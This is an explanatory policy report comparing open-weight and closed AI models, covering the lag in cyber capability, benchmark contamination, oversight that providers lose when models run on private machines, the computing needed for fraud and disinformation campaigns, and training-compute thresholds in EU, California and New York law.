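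The study also left open whether open models would keep up with the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had observed, and neither open model came close to matching them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. After a sudden advance at the frontier, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

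Other measurements are close to AISI's. According to 4o4-ai, the newsletter *Import AI* described a study that put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind, grading tasks by how long they take human security professionals. Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in October 2026. The tests differ too much for the small rise since July to show a trend. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could help attackers by turning published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

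Developers can influence the cyber lag by choosing what to train on. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training data, which reduced the model's ability to write exploits but left most of it intact. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of writing exploits, compared with 90.5% for an earlier version trained with that material.

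### Do public benchmarks flatter open models?

Developers can train a model on a public benchmark, or on questions that resemble it, which raises the score more than the ability it is supposed to measure. If developers of open models do this more than developers of closed models, the lag between open and closed models will look shorter than it is.

Some evidence suggests that open models may trail closed ones by more than public benchmarks show. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind where the questions were public and eight to ten months behind where they were private. Epoch AI's newer furniture test, built from 60 photos of three assembly jobs, also showed a longer lag than its general index. The gap for a single model can also vary widely between tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 66.4%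 for Claude Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild entire programs, it scored 31.5% against 65.0% for a closed model, and on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 39.4% against 65.8%.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, sees a similar pattern when models are put to use. 4o4-ai quotes him as saying that closed models "tend to be more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores. Lambert also says he was surprised that the closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more computing power their developers have.

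Part of the difference between public and private tests could have other explanations. The private tests measure different skills, including more abstract reasoning. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through third-party hosts, whose software errors can lower the models' scores. AISI's tests are not a standard leaderboard either, yet GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on the narrow tasks. Four months is probably too short as a general estimate, and six to ten months is more plausible for demanding work. Underestimating the lag matters more to a government planning how much time it has than to a hobbyist choosing a model.

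### Will the leaders keep their lead?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho argues that a tenfold disadvantage in computing is hard to overcome. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Ho considers three ways for such companies to catch up:

- They could invent better methods, but experiments need computing too, and richer companies can pay more for researchers.
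- They could copy the leaders' methods, but a new training run might take three months, during which the leaders move on, and the leaders can copy them in return.
- They could train on the leaders' outputs. Ho thinks this helps most and can save several times the computing, though probably not ten times.

Ho concludes that smaller developers can follow closely but probably cannot lead, though he admits that the evidence is limited. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in at least one area, training models directly on feedback from their users. Developers who publish weights for others to run do not receive that feedback.

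Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a growing advantage in computing will eventually matter little. A "meek" model is one that somebody trains or runs on a small, fixed budget. The argument rests on a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. Loss falls with training computation *C* roughly as

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

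No amount of computing can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in *C* cuts the remaining loss above that level by about 30%, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

Suppose two developers both begin with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations. Better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and algorithms (2.8-fold) help both equally, but one developer also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, the historical rate at the frontier. Putting these figures into the formula gives the loss above the floor:

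| Year | Frontier budget | Meek model | Frontier model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 12 | $4.3 billion | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.061 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though by year 12 the frontier developer is spending over four million times as much. The timing depends heavily on the exponent, and with an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

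For people who only run models, Gundlach and colleagues expect much faster convergence. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford a model ten times as large, which under the usual rules for efficient training has had about 100 times as much training computation. They assume, based on falling token prices, that the affordable size grows ninefold a year. That is reasonable for rented computing, but memory, which matters most on private machines, has grown far more slowly. Nvidia's top gaming card had 24 GB in 2022 and 32 GB in 2025. Owners of these cards rely mainly on developers making more capable models that fit in the same memory.

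Gundlach and colleagues checked their argument against real data and found partial support. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens drew closer to the best models at any price. Comparing models by number of parameters instead gave inconclusive results, and the gap seemed constant or growing. The argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. The researchers concede that it may fail for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, as leading models increasingly do.

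Whether the gap closes also depends on how it is measured. A year later, some of the same researchers proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the gap always vanishes in the long run if the measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does. Measures without a limit preserve a gap unless they grow extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

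Both can be true of the same pair of models. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and a small model fails at 1% of them and a large one at 0.1%. Later, both failure rates fall tenfold.

| | Small model | Large model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on a ten-step task, before | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 points |
| Success on a ten-step task, after | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, before | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
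| Longest task with a 50% chance of success, after | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

The choice of model will soon stop mattering to people who only need ten-step tasks, but those who want an agent to work unattended for weeks will keep paying for the large one. The measured lags are consistent with this. Open models come closest on short tests with a fixed maximum score, and GLM-5.2 fell further behind on AISI's 32-step attack than on the narrow tasks.

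Fogelson and colleagues apply the distinction to dangerous capabilities. Where the danger begins at a fixed level of skill, as in the earlier pathogen example, small developers will eventually reach that level too. Other harms have no natural limit, and attackers with the most computing may continue to have an advantage in how many targets they can hit at once or how quickly they can adapt to a defender. Even where the gap between large and small developers eventually closes, it may widen for years first. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window", in which only a few large developers have the most capable models and can learn how to make them safe before others catch up.

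## What oversight is lost when a model runs on a private machine?

A closed model's developer handles every request, whereas no outside company handles requests to a model on a private machine. Two arrangements fall between these: paying a company that hosts open-weight models to process requests, and renting accelerators to run the model oneself.

### What a provider can do

The provider of a closed model has seven main powers. It can:

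- identify its customers, for example through payment details or proof of identity;
- log requests and answers, so that staff can investigate later;
- screen requests and block suspicious ones;
- limit how much each account can use;
- ban accounts;
- repair faults by changing the model or the filters around it;
- withdraw the model.

Some of these powers depend on others. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research institute RAND, Puri (2026) points out that the script for a telephone fraud can sound much like an ordinary sales call. A filter that looks at one request at a time may therefore miss the fraud. A provider with logs can notice that one account has asked for thousands of such scripts and ban that account. The ban works better if the provider knows who the customer is, because otherwise the customer can open another account.

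Logs can also reveal new kinds of attack. Anthropic's report on how attackers misuse its models included 13,873 observations of malicious activity, all matching categories in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. But the catalogue had no separate entry for the behaviour that set the most dangerous users apart, such as letting AI direct an attack with no human involved. An investigator who saw only the damage would find that behaviour much harder to recognise. The count excludes any misuse that Anthropic missed.

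Governments can also act through a provider. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) for 26 June, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic suspended its most capable models that month under regulatory pressure. The US government then asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials could make such requests because each company still held the only copies of its weights.

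Running a model on a private machine removes the provider's controls, but those controls are already imperfect. Customers can use stolen accounts or split a harmful job into innocent-looking requests, and some businesses negotiate terms under which the provider keeps no logs.

### Four places to run a model

| Power | Developer's own service | Open-weight model on another company's service | Rented accelerators | One's own machine |
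| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify customers | Yes | The host can | The rental company knows who pays, but not always who uses the model | No |
| Log use | Yes | The host can | Hours, power and network traffic, but not normally the requests | Only the owner can |
| Screen requests | Yes | The host can | Only the renter can | Only the owner can |
| Limit volume | Yes | The host can | By limiting chips or hours | Only the machine's speed limits it |
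| Ban accounts | Yes | Yes, but the user can go to another host | Yes, but the user can take the weights elsewhere | No |
| Repair faults | Yes, for everyone at once | The host must install the new version | The renter must install it | The owner must install it |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Each host decides for itself | No | No |

When another company hosts the model, most of the developer's oversight powers pass to that host. The host may be less willing to use them because it did not build the model, may know little about its weaknesses, and competes with other companies that offer the same weights. A user banned by one host can send the same requests to another the same day, whereas someone banned from a closed model cannot get that model anywhere else.

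The biggest loss of oversight comes with the move to rented accelerators, because no outside company reads the requests any more. The rental company sees that a customer used eight chips for a week, but they could have been used for almost anything. It can still end the contract if the police or another company reports an attack from its machines. A private machine has no rental company that could cut off access. A shop may know who bought a graphics card, but most people buy gaming cards to play games, so a sale is weak evidence that the buyer runs AI.

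When a model runs on a private machine, outsiders can oversee its use only if the owner lets them. The owner can still supervise other users. A hospital that runs a model for its staff, for example, can log every request, install a filter and suspend an employee's access. The loss of outside oversight matters little when the owner is a hospital worried about careless staff, but it matters a great deal when the owner is the person planning the misuse.

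### Faults that nobody can recall

The same powers help developers fix accidental flaws. Suppose a coding model tends to leave a particular security hole in the programs it writes. On the developer's own service, engineers can correct the model, and every user gets the corrected version with their next request. If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish new weights but cannot make anyone install them. It usually has no list of the people who hold the old weights, so it cannot warn them directly, whereas car makers can recall a faulty vehicle because somebody keeps a register of owners.

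People also compress a model's weights, retrain them for special purposes or distil them into smaller models, and then share the results under new names. Each version may still have the original fault, and its users may not know which model it came from. Chips with built-in weights would make repair even harder, since replacing the model would mean buying another chip.

Private use makes faults harder to discover. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 replies, a service that sends a million replies a day will give about ten such answers daily, and its staff may spot the pattern. A private user may see only one in several years and take it for a fluke. The developer never sees it unless the user reports it.

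However, central control can also cause accidents. A provider's bad update reaches every customer at once, sometimes without notice. A clinic that runs a model on its own machine can keep the version it has tested for as long as it likes. For users who need predictable behaviour, this may matter more than quick repairs.

### How much computing a harmful campaign needs

Puri's paper is the most detailed attempt to link small models to misuse. It defines low-compute models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, roughly the size that fits on a gaming graphics card. It argues that rules aimed at large amounts of computing barely affect these models.

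Puri first measured how fast models were shrinking, using results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Each model's score was its average on six tests in areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that beat a given score and recorded the 25th-percentile size, meaning that a quarter of them were that size or smaller. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The trend was similar on each of the six tests.

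The tenfold figure calls for some caution because the 35% standard was modest. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. The figure also depends on what people upload. If they upload many small models that pass the standard, the 25th percentile falls even if the smallest passing model stays the same size. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests. The data also seem to end around May 2025, before the release of the stronger small models described earlier.

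The second part of the study estimated how much computing a campaign would take. Puri chose past cases of email fraud against a company, scams with cloned voices, fake sexual images and political disinformation, and calculated what it would take to produce the same material with AI. The method was as follows:

1. Break each campaign into pieces of text, images and speech.
2. Measure the arithmetic and memory traffic for each kind of piece on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017.
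3. Add up the pieces many times with randomly chosen model sizes, message lengths and durations, to get a range.
4. Extend the range tenfold in both directions, to allow for tasks the simulation left out and for more efficient software.

A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri writes that someone could buy them on eBay for thousands of dollars. US export controls covered neither chip.

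A rough check supports the result for text. The simulated disinformation campaign needs at most 10 million tokens over two to four weeks. A single RTX 5090 gaming card could generate that many in about 23 hours without batching, at the 119 tokens a second calculated earlier, so computing power would be a minor obstacle for the organiser.

### Why officials cannot simply lower the limits

One response would be to set limits on computing low enough to catch such campaigns. Puri tested this idea by estimating how much computation five legitimate workloads need.

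| Workload | Trillions of operations |
| --- | --- |
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a day of email for fraud in a 1,000-person organisation | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 1–10 million |

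Puri reports that each workload needs more computation than any of the campaigns. For the call centre and the email filter, this is hard to reconcile with the paper's own assumptions. The disinformation campaign involves 2.5 million to 10 million tokens from models with 2 billion to 30 billion parameters. At the usual two operations per parameter for each token, it needs between 10,000 trillion and 600,000 trillion operations, far more than the table gives for either workload.

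The argument still holds despite this problem, because it requires only that some important legitimate work take as much computing as the campaigns. Training the advertising system clearly does, and the protein research takes roughly as much. An RTX 5090, a gaming card, would perform 600,000 trillion operations in about 48 minutes at its rated speed. A limit that caught the campaign would therefore also catch anyone who used such a card heavily for an hour, and officials could not tell from the amount of computing who was running a campaign.

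Limits on computing can still restrain harms that grow with scale, such as Puri's examples of mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones. But a fairly small campaign of fraud or disinformation may be enough to do harm.

### From capability to harm

Puri's calculation shows that a criminal could afford to run small models. It assumes that the models are good enough for the job, which Puri concedes nobody has fully proved. Some evidence supports the assumption, including an experiment Puri cites in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In other studies, people detected fake faces and speech from very small models only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Epoch AI reported in December 2026 that American adults correctly identified images from recent AI models 54% of the time, down from 71% for early versions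 of the image generator Midjourney, though it did not single out small models.

The evidence is less direct for fraudulent email. In the experiment Puri cites, the closed model Claude 3.5 wrote messages as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri notes that several open models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a ranking by user votes. A model can please voters in ordinary conversation without being equally good at deception, but it would be surprising if small models could not write a convincing email by late 2026.

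Convincing material is also only part of a crime. In Puri's email simulation, the attacker starts with control of the company's email accounts, and getting that control may well be the hardest step. Somebody then has to collect the money without getting caught. Tasks such as breaking into a network are harder for a model. In the AI Security Institute's tests, even the best open models, which are much too big for a gaming card, stalled partway through a long attack.

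Puri also points to rising crime. One security company reported that phishing increased by 1,265% in the year after October 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Such figures do not show how much of the increase was due to AI, and investigators rarely learn which model a criminal used, let alone where it ran.

Polls are another way to look for harm. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports on two polls that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026. They found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents since the launch of Claude Fable 5, a closed model with strong hacking skills. Polls also count crimes that victims never report. In a February 2026 poll from AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, only 28% of those asked had reported a scam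 to local or state authorities, and 15% to federal law enforcement.

What two polls can detect depends on their size and on how common the incident is. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a separate survey with Ipsos, had 2,015 respondents. If the cyber polls were about that size, the share of victims would have to rise this much for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference:

| Share in the first poll | Share needed in the second |
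| --- | --- |
| 30% | 34% |
| 10% | 12.8% |
| 1% | 2.1% |

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so a rise from 10% to 12.8% would mean about 7.5 million more victims. Two such polls would probably detect a sudden rise in stolen accounts that large, but they could easily miss a 50% increase in a crime that affects 1% of adults.

The wording of the question also affects whether a poll can detect an increase in attacks. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that about nine in ten Americans had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted scam, and that 17% had lost money to a scam. A question about attempts could hardly show an increase, because nearly everyone already answers yes. Answers to questions about whether something has ever happened also barely change in three months. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 29% of American adults had had an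 online account hacked at some point and that 10% had been victims of ransomware, which locks a computer until the owner pays. A poll that counts victims will also show no change if criminals attack the same people twice as often.

Polls of individuals also miss most harm to organisations. Reported data breaches rose in the first half of 2026, according to an Identity Theft Resource Center count cited in International Business Times' *AI Is Getting Consistently Better At Hacking. Data Breach Notices Are Climbing* (2026). People may learn months later, or never, that a breach exposed their data.

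A more dramatic claim came from 24/7 Wall St. (2026), whose article *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* repeated a social media post that credited "Rand Group" with an estimate that incidents had risen from 3,500 a year to almost 10,000. The article gives no method or definition of an incident, so the estimate deserves little weight. Even if it were right, it would not contradict the polls. If each of the 6,500 extra incidents affected one adult, about one American adult in 41,500 would be affected, and a poll of 2,000 people would most likely include none of them.

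Better defence may have kept the number of victims down. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious software flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun using their strongest models to find such flaws before attackers could. If attack and defence both improved, a flat poll result would hide an increase in attackers' abilities.

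The polls are even weaker evidence about private machines, because Fable 5 is a closed model and Anthropic can monitor its users and block their requests. Going by the lag that Epoch AI measured in October 2026, the best open-weight model at that time was about as good at cyber tasks as closed models had been in March or April, before Fable 5 came out. The public therefore could not yet download a model with Fable 5's cyber skills when the polls were taken in September. A question about cyber incidents would also miss disinformation, one of the harms in Puri's study. The polls are decent evidence against a sudden, very large rise in everyday cybercrime in mid-2026, but they leave Puri's warning about small private models mostly untested.

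### What private running is good for

Most people who run models privately have ordinary reasons, and confidentiality is probably the strongest. The logs that let a provider catch a criminal also contain patients' symptoms, lawyers' case files and companies' plans. Thieves can steal those logs and courts can demand them. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published when the company released its gpt-oss models, argued that open weights suit governments and institutions whose data cannot leave the country or that cannot use an outside cloud service. A domestic hosting company could keep the data in the country and still monitor use, but institutions that cannot use an outside cloud service need to run the model on their own machines.

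Private users also do not depend on a provider's decisions. Anthropic's suspension in June 2026 is a good example of oversight from a regulator's point of view, but customers who had built products on those models lost access to them for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Foreign customers had no say in the American policy behind it. Providers also raise prices, retire old models and ration use when they run short of chips, while someone who holds the weights can keep working through all of these changes.

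A model on a local machine also works without an internet connection, which helps on a ship, in a remote clinic or after a disaster cuts the network. OpenAI argues in its essay that open weights also lower barriers for smaller organisations and poorer countries, which can adapt a model to their own needs. OpenAI has its own interests here, since in the same essay it describes AI models as a form of soft power and says it wants other countries to build on American ones.

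Support for open weights extends to companies that mainly sell closed models. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) for 28 July, again citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both warned against an American crackdown on open-weight systems. Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted a ban, though he also called for measures to slow China's AI development. Huang's position is less surprising because Nvidia sells chips to the people who run these models.

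Outside researchers also benefit from having a model's weights, and some of their work improves oversight. They can examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it to see whether its safety training holds, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A closed provider can change or retire a model halfway through a study, or refuse access to a critic. Yang and Armour could measure the energy use of 86 models because they had the weights, and Puri's evidence on how fast models were shrinking came entirely from models that anyone can download.

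## Do laws based on training compute still cover the right models?

People can run a model privately only after a developer has trained it and its weights have become available. Legislators in Europe and the United States have therefore placed safety duties on developers, and they use training compute thresholds to decide which developers are covered. As of December 2026, the EU's threshold probably still covers the leading models. California's threshold is ten times higher and misses some of them. A model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card usually falls below both thresholds.

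### What each law requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act also requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for weaknesses and protect it against theft. These duties apply whatever the company's revenue. However, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

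California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. National Law Review explains that any developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified one. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the final bill. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, under the text in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

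New York's RAISE Act originally had a cost test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and to models distilled from them for more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes both states' frameworks as inspired by SB 53.

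| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for the heaviest duties | $500 million |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test and secure the model | Publish transparency reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework |
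| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours |

The American threshold comes from the 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. That order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen. None of the laws in the table has a separate threshold for a particular danger.

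No federal law has replaced the order. CSIS finds that American bills often combine a high training-compute threshold with a test of computing cost or revenue. A draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would use the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

### How a fixed number goes out of date

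Suppose training a model with some dangerous skill takes 10^26 operations today. If better algorithms cut that figure sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers can soon train a model with the same skill without reaching either threshold.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same skill | Above California's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | Exactly at it | Yes |
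| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | No | No |

If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the compute needed to train a model with this skill drops below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. If they improved only threefold a year, this would take 25 months, which is still quick compared with amending a law. At the sixfold rate, a capability that needed 10^25 operations when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 needs about 1.5 × 10^23 now.

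Cheaper hardware lets more companies cross the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that faster computers and continued investment could gradually bring many more developers under SB 53. If an H100 chip runs at 40% of its rated speed and rents for $2 an hour, a training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. With computing per dollar growing 49% a year, the same run would cost $63 million after two years and $19 million after five.

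A fixed threshold can therefore cover both too many companies and too few dangerous models. Changing the number does not fix both problems, because the right change depends on the law's purpose. Legislators who want to cover models above a fixed level of skill would need to lower the threshold each year as algorithms improve. Those who want to cover only the leading developers would need to raise it as the largest training runs grow. The table assumes that those runs keep doubling in size every six months, as they had from 2010 until Sastry and colleagues wrote.

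| Aim | Threshold after two years | Cost of a run that size by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the number alone | 10^26 | $63 million |
| Keep covering the same skill | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| Keep covering only the largest runs | 1.6 × 10^27 | $1 billion |

California's legislators mostly chose to focus on the most advanced models. Their law calls for a yearly review of the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. But the law also includes a finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

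Neither law updates its compute threshold automatically. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold. Article 51 of the Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so, but it gives no formula. In California, an earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly review by the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. The first review is due by 1 January 2027.

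### What Anthropic's disclosure means under each law

California's reviewers can now consider a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. The figure includes both the initial training on text and the later training by trial and error (reinforcement learning), according to a clarification from Anthropic reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

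Suppose one of these models took 5 × 10^25 operations.

In the EU, the model is five times over the threshold of 10^25 operations, so every duty applies. Kaplan wrote that many of the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26, but a model could use eight times less and still exceed 10^25. The disclosure therefore does not show that any Claude model is exempt from the EU's rules.

**In California**, it is not a frontier model, and Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for it. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because the law applies that term to anyone who has trained, or started to train, even one frontier model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan's wording does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. If they did, Anthropic has to meet SB 53's duties for those models, including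 the heaviest ones, which apply because of its revenue. If no Claude model had ever crossed the threshold, the law would not cover Anthropic at all, even though it is one of the world's leading AI companies.

**In New York**, the result should be much the same once the RAISE Act takes effect, because its amended definitions follow California's.

The 2023 executive order would not have required a report on this model either. Anthropic publishes safety assessments of its models anyway, so the immediate loss of information may be small, but the law matters more for a company that would rather not publish such assessments.

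The disclosure also matters for proposals to raise the EU's compute threshold. Hardware-Level Governance reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, with periodic reviews, because the largest training runs kept growing. If the Commission had done so before 2026, most of that year's Claude models would no longer have been presumed to pose systemic risk, and officials would have had to designate them one by one.

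Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a model has crossed a compute threshold. Researchers had estimated Claude's training compute for years and, by Kaplan's account, usually overestimated it, so they could not reliably tell which models had crossed 10^26. Regulators in the EU and the United States also depend on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical means of confirming that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has declared all its runs.

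### Where open-weight models fall

A common rule of thumb is that training on text takes about six operations per active parameter for each training token. This underestimates the total because it leaves out reinforcement learning, but it is good enough to show where the open models described earlier fall relative to the laws' compute thresholds.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Training tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
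| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 62 trillion | 620 trillion |

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on that much text would have taken about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on one gaming card, would have taken 5.8 × 10^24, below both thresholds. Developers of general-purpose models below the EU's threshold still have lighter duties, such as documentation, but they don't have to assess systemic risks.

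Small models fall below the thresholds partly because legislators wanted to spare small developers. But Qwen3.8-27B can do things that only much larger models could do two years ago. CSIS also notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose obligations only on developers, so someone who downloads a model above the thresholds and runs it at home has no duties under either law.

### Four ways to stay below the line

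Developers can also stay below a threshold by changing how they build or use a model. *Beyond Training* summarises four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos. How well these work depends on the law's wording as well as the engineering.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A company can make a small open-weight model excellent at a task such as finding software flaws with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the original run's total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one long training run into stages. However, the law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model with 10^23 operations of its own therefore appears to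 be outside the law, however capable the result. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat such a company as the model's provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Reusing components is similar, but the developer takes only parts of older models. It might attach an existing image-recognition network to a new language model and train just the connection between them. The system then benefits from computation that another company did years earlier. If each developer counts only its own computation, they may all stay below the threshold.

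In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, enlarges it by adding or copying layers, and continues training. The larger model starts with most of what the small one learned, so it needs less computation than a model of the same size trained from scratch. The EU and California would both count the computation used to train the small model if the same developer trained it. The technique is therefore more an efficiency gain than a loophole, and it adds to the drift calculated above.

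Extra inference can improve a model's results without further training. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 10% of attempts, and software can check whether a solution works. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The user pays for 20 answers instead of one, but the model's training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* describes a hypothetical capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it uses repeated attempts or longer reasoning. Not every task will allow a hundredfold reduction, and repeated attempts help much less when answers are hard to check, as with a plan for a laboratory experiment.

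Extra inference is the hardest of these four for legislators to address. They can widen the definition of training to include fine-tuning or older components, but a developer often doesn't know at release how much compute its users will devote to each question. *Beyond Training* found that the EU Act, the 2023 American order and the British code of practice for frontier AI all put duties on training compute and none on inference.

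Distillation is another gap, and it matters more for small models. A student model may need very little training compute because it learns from examples generated by a compute-intensive teacher model. The recitals of the EU Act, which explain how to read it, count synthetic data generation towards a model's total compute, so the compute used to generate the examples should count, though the compute used to train the teacher may not. New York's original bill explicitly covered distilled models, but SB 53's definition does not mention distillation.

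### Should laws use compute at all?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks training-compute thresholds are shortsighted. *Beyond Training* summarises her argument that these thresholds depend on a stable relationship between training compute and risk, but more compute does not always make a model more dangerous, and some of the risk comes from how people use a model after release. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, which came close to the far larger R1 on AIME, supports her point.

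Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points, but think a threshold should only identify the models that deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* reports that Pistillo and colleagues support thresholds if regulators also test capabilities and monitor models after release, and that Erben and colleagues explain how to define, measure and update the EU's figure. Ansari, who wrote *Beyond Training*, calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

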